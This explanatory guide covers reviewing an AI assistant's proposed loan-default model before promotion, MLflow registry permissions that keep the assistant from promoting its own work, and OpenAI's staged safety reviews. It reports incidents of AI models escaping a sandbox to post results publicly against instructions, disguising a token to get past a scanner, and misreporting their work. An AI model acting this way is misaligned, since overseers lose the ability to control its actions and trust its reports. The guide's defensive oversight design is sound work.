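| Decision | When it makes sense | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | Every must-pass condition holds and the gain pays for the switch | The candidate replaces the incumbent |
| Promote with limits | The evidence is good for some uses and thin for others | The candidate handles only small loans, say, until a fixed date |
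| Run in parallel | Past data can't settle a question about live use | Both models score every application, and the lender acts only on the incumbent's scores |
| Return for rework | Somebody can fix the faults, and a fixed version might be worth having | The assistant gets a list of changes, and the new version goes through review again |
| Reject | Even a repaired version would probably not pay | The incumbent stays, and the lender records why |

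A parallel run is a good way to expose faults in live data. If the lender had run the original candidate this way, somebody could have noticed on the first morning that "collection_calls_90d" was zero for every applicant. A parallel run takes much longer to show which model predicts better, because a loan can take months or years to default.

Limits are also appropriate when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. In that case, the Federal Reserve suggests restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The limits should have an end date, so that someone has to review the evidence again before use continues.

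### Findings that block promotion

Any one of three findings should block promotion, however good the rest of the scorecard looks: a headline number that nobody can trace to a run, leakage, or a failed must-pass condition. If the headline number is untraceable or inflated by leakage, the lender doesn't know how well the model performs, so it can't weigh that performance against the fault. A failed must-pass condition should block promotion even when the lender knows how well the model performs, because it decided beforehand that no score would make up for this fault. If a manager wants to waive the condition anyway, the record should give the manager's name, the reason and the date the waiver ends.

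A check that nobody did counts as not passed. Otherwise, someone could meet a calibration requirement by leaving calibration out of the report.

Rounding errors, a wrong figure in a footnote and words like "clearly" usually need only a correction. So does a hallucinated feature that appears only in the prose, like the loan report's "employment_stability_index", but the assistant has to regenerate the whole list of top features from the saved model rather than just delete the name. The reviewer should compare the corrected report with the old one line by line, since an assistant asked to fix one sentence may rewrite others.

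### How much review a promotion needs

The depth of a review should depend on how much harm a wrong promotion could do and how easily the lender could undo that harm. Putting the old model back may take a minute, but the lender can't take back the loans it made in the meantime. A model that sets the order in which customers get a reminder email needs less review, because a bad week does little damage and the lender can correct the order the next week.

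The times below are rough estimates for a report about as long as the lender's, with a complete folder of records:

| Step | Light review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Check that the code, predictions and run list are there (5 minutes) | Also compare file fingerprints and data versions (1 hour) |
| Numbers | Trace the two that matter most (10 minutes) | Trace all of them and rerun at least one (3 hours) |
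| Features | Look up the top five and when each is recorded (15 minutes) | Check every input, the code that builds it and the row counts, then refit (8 hours) |
| Metrics | Compare the models at equal numbers flagged (10 minutes) | Add costs, calibration and results by group (4 hours) |
| Conclusion | Find out how many runs there were (10 minutes) | Add a paired interval, a retrained incumbent and a test on new loans (8 hours) |
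| Second opinion | None | Another reviewer and an AI checker (4 hours) |
| Record | Half a page (10 minutes) | The full record (2 hours) |
| Total | About 1 hour | About 30 hours |

Even in a light review, the reviewer should be somebody other than the person who instructed the assistant. If the reviewer finds anything that would block promotion, the light review should become a full one.

A full 30-hour review of one model costs $3,000 at $100 an hour. Promoting the original candidate could have cost the lender $222,000, so the review would pay for itself if it raised the chance of stopping a mistake of that size by about 1.4 percentage points.

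### The completed loan review

The reviewer refitted the candidate without the late column and set its threshold so that it flags 600 loans, as the incumbent does. The corrected scorecard looks like this beside the assistant's:

| | Original: incumbent | Original: candidate | Corrected: incumbent | Corrected: candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| AUC | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
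| Loans flagged | Not given | Not given | 600 | 600 |
| Defaults caught | Not given | Not given | 150 | 147 |
| False alarms | Not given | Not given | 450 | 453 |
| Cost of errors | Not given | Not given | $840,000 | $855,600 |

The candidate's lead in accuracy came from flagging fewer loans, and it disappears when both models flag the same number. The candidate's corrected AUC is the average of the 20 original runs, which all used the late column.

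The names, dates and version numbers in the review record are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Replace the incumbent with the candidate (assistant's report, 2 November) |
| Models | Incumbent, version 7; original candidate, version 8; refitted candidate, version 9; a fingerprint for each file |
| Data | Loan table as of 30 September; list of the 10,000 test loans, 300 of which defaulted |
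| Code and assistant | Version of the evaluation script; name and version of the assistant; its instructions |
| Criteria | Cost of errors at 600 flags; at least ten more defaults caught; four must-pass conditions. Written on 6 November, after the assistant's report but before the comparison at 600 flags |
| Findings | One named feature does not exist. "collection_calls_90d" leaks. The models had different thresholds. The reported AUC was the best of 20 runs, and the lead is within selection noise |
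| Checks done | All four numbers traced; accuracy recalculated from saved predictions; every input checked against the data dictionary; row counts; refit; run list |
| Checks not done | Calibration; results by group; test on new loans; more than one seed for the refit; anything on rejected applicants |
| Decision | Return for rework |
| Changes required | Retrain both methods without the late column, with equal numbers of seeds; choose seeds without the test loans; have a colleague score the chosen models and the incumbent on recent loans; flag equal numbers of loans |
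| Reviewers and approver | A data scientist from another team and a collections manager; approved by the head of credit risk, 13 November |
| Dissent | The project's owner wanted to start a parallel run with version 9 at once. The approver disagreed, because a new version is due in two weeks and the run would have to start again |
| Conditions for reversal | If a later version goes live, restore the incumbent when any input is empty or constant for a day, or when the share of applications flagged stays outside 4% to 8% for a week |

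The lender wrote the criteria late, after seeing the assistant's results, and anyone reading the record can see that. The criteria will be in place before the next test.

The conditions for reversal use signals that appear within days, because waiting for defaults would take too long. People can agree on these conditions more easily now than after someone's project is live and its numbers have started to look odd.

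Rejecting the candidate would have been defensible too. Both models caught 122 of the same defaults, the refitted candidate alone caught another 25, and the incumbent alone caught another 28. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

−3 ± 1.96 × √(25 + 28)

or from 17 fewer defaults to 11 more. The refitted candidate may therefore be no worse than the incumbent, but even 11 more defaults would save only $57,200, against $50,000 for the switch. The lender returned it because the assistant can do the rework cheaply, and the retrained incumbent might turn out to be an improvement in its own right.

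### Stopping the assistant from promoting its own model

Any rule the lender has against the assistant approving its own work has little force if the assistant's account can put a model into service. Many organisations keep their models in a *model registry*, a store of numbered versions. In the registry of MLflow, an open-source program, each version links to the run that produced it, and a movable label called an alias can mark the version in use. If the live system loads whichever version has the alias "champion", moving the alias to another version promotes that version. People can also attach a tag such as "validation_status: approved", but the tag is only a note and doesn't affect which version the system loads.

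According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, adding a version, tagging it and moving an alias all require the same permission, to update the registered model (the named entry that holds the versions). An assistant that can add its candidate as a version of the live model can therefore also tag it as approved and put it into service. Whoever creates a registered model automatically gets full control of it.

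The lender can avoid this with two registered models:

1. A person creates both, for example "loan-default-candidates" and "loan-default-live".
2. The assistant gets its own account, which can edit the candidates but only read the live model.
3. After the review, the approver checks the file's fingerprint, registers the file under the live name and moves the alias.
4. The live system loads models only from the live entry.

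The assistant's account shouldn't have a general right to edit every model. As MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains, when several ordinary permissions apply to the same model, the highest one takes effect, so adding a read-only permission for the live model wouldn't stop the account from editing it. Since version 3.17, an administrator can override the other permissions with an explicit DENY, but this also stops the account from reading the live model, which the assistant must do to test it. Version 3.17 also introduced separate permissions for model versions. These apply to the versions of every registered model the account can read, so two entries with separate permissions are still simpler.

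These restrictions don't apply to administrators, and they take effect only once somebody switches on the login system, which is off by default. The built-in administrator account also starts with a password published in the public documentation, so the lender should change it immediately.

A shared computer is another weak point because MLflow lets users save their passwords in an unencrypted file. An assistant running on a data scientist's laptop might be able to read that file and act as that person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around a scanner that had blocked it for using an authentication token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. The assistant should therefore work on a machine that holds no one else's passwords.

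Somebody should test the arrangement by logging in as the assistant and trying to move the alias. The server should reject the request with a "403 Forbidden" message.

Even then, one account with the right permission can move the alias, and nothing in MLflow's permission table requires the account's owner to have read the review. Databricks sells a managed version of the registry with somewhat more structure. Its *List transition requests* describes requests to move a version to another stage as separate records, each with the requester's username and the time. Creating a registered model there also requires specific privileges, according to *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, whereas MLflow's table lists no required permission for this.

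### OpenAI's review between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company makes promotion decisions about far more capable models. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to release outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

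The safeguards change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI is less certain that a model will behave as intended, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation then offers less protection, and safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring. Similarly, a lender's model that was safe to test on past loans may need new safeguards once it affects applicants.

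Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, the expert reviewers on the Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and they make recommendations to the company's leadership. The leadership, which also has to think about competitors and revenue, approves or rejects these recommendations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

OpenAI supplements fixed tests in these decisions with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, according to its *How we measure alignment*. It also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.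 The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk.

OpenAI had promoted the model that split the token only for restricted, monitored internal use, and these limits proved useful. In one session, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted them publicly on GitHub. The existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and replayed a small set of earlier sessions with stronger safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. A lender can similarly keep the applications on which an earlier model failed and test every new candidate on them.

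OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model reported its work poorly, is closer to a return for rework. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at disclosing obstacles, though it may still be better than GPT-6.1. When a model comes back from rework, the reviewer should first test for the fault that sent it back.

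### When review becomes a formality or a bottleneck

One objection to mandatory review is that people stop taking it seriously. Reviewers get used to approving, deadlines get shorter, and eventually a signature no longer shows that anyone checked the results. There is some reason to worry about this at AI companies. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

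There is also evidence that OpenAI's reviews sometimes change the outcome. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, testified in court that it had formally requested model delays twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. The two requests are hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee considered, but they suggest that it did not approve everything put before it.

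Outside reviewers may help if they can report what they were unable to check. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The "checks not done" entry in the lender's record also lets readers see the limits of a review.

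A lender can also check its own records for signs that review is only a formality. Suppose 10% of reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. The chance of 50 reviews in a row finding nothing serious is then 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. Such a run could mean that the assistant is very good or that reviewers aren't really checking its reports. The lender can test which by planting errors in reports and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

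The other objection is that review causes delays. OpenAI accepts that its requirements slow down releases. If the lender gets 10,000 applications a year and a good candidate would catch ten more defaults among them, a two-week delay costs about $2,000. The same delay could cost far more when a fraud model is under attack, but in that case it is better to promote the candidate with limits than to skip the review.

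The queue may be the harder problem, because an assistant can produce a new candidate every night, while one person working full time can finish about one full review a week. The lender can have a script reject any candidate that fails a must-pass condition or doesn't beat the incumbent by the agreed margin, so a person reviews only the rest. But if 30 candidates go through the script and one passes, it may have passed by luck, like the best of 20 seeds. The other 29 belong in the list of runs, and the candidate that passed needs a test on loans that weren't used in the selection.
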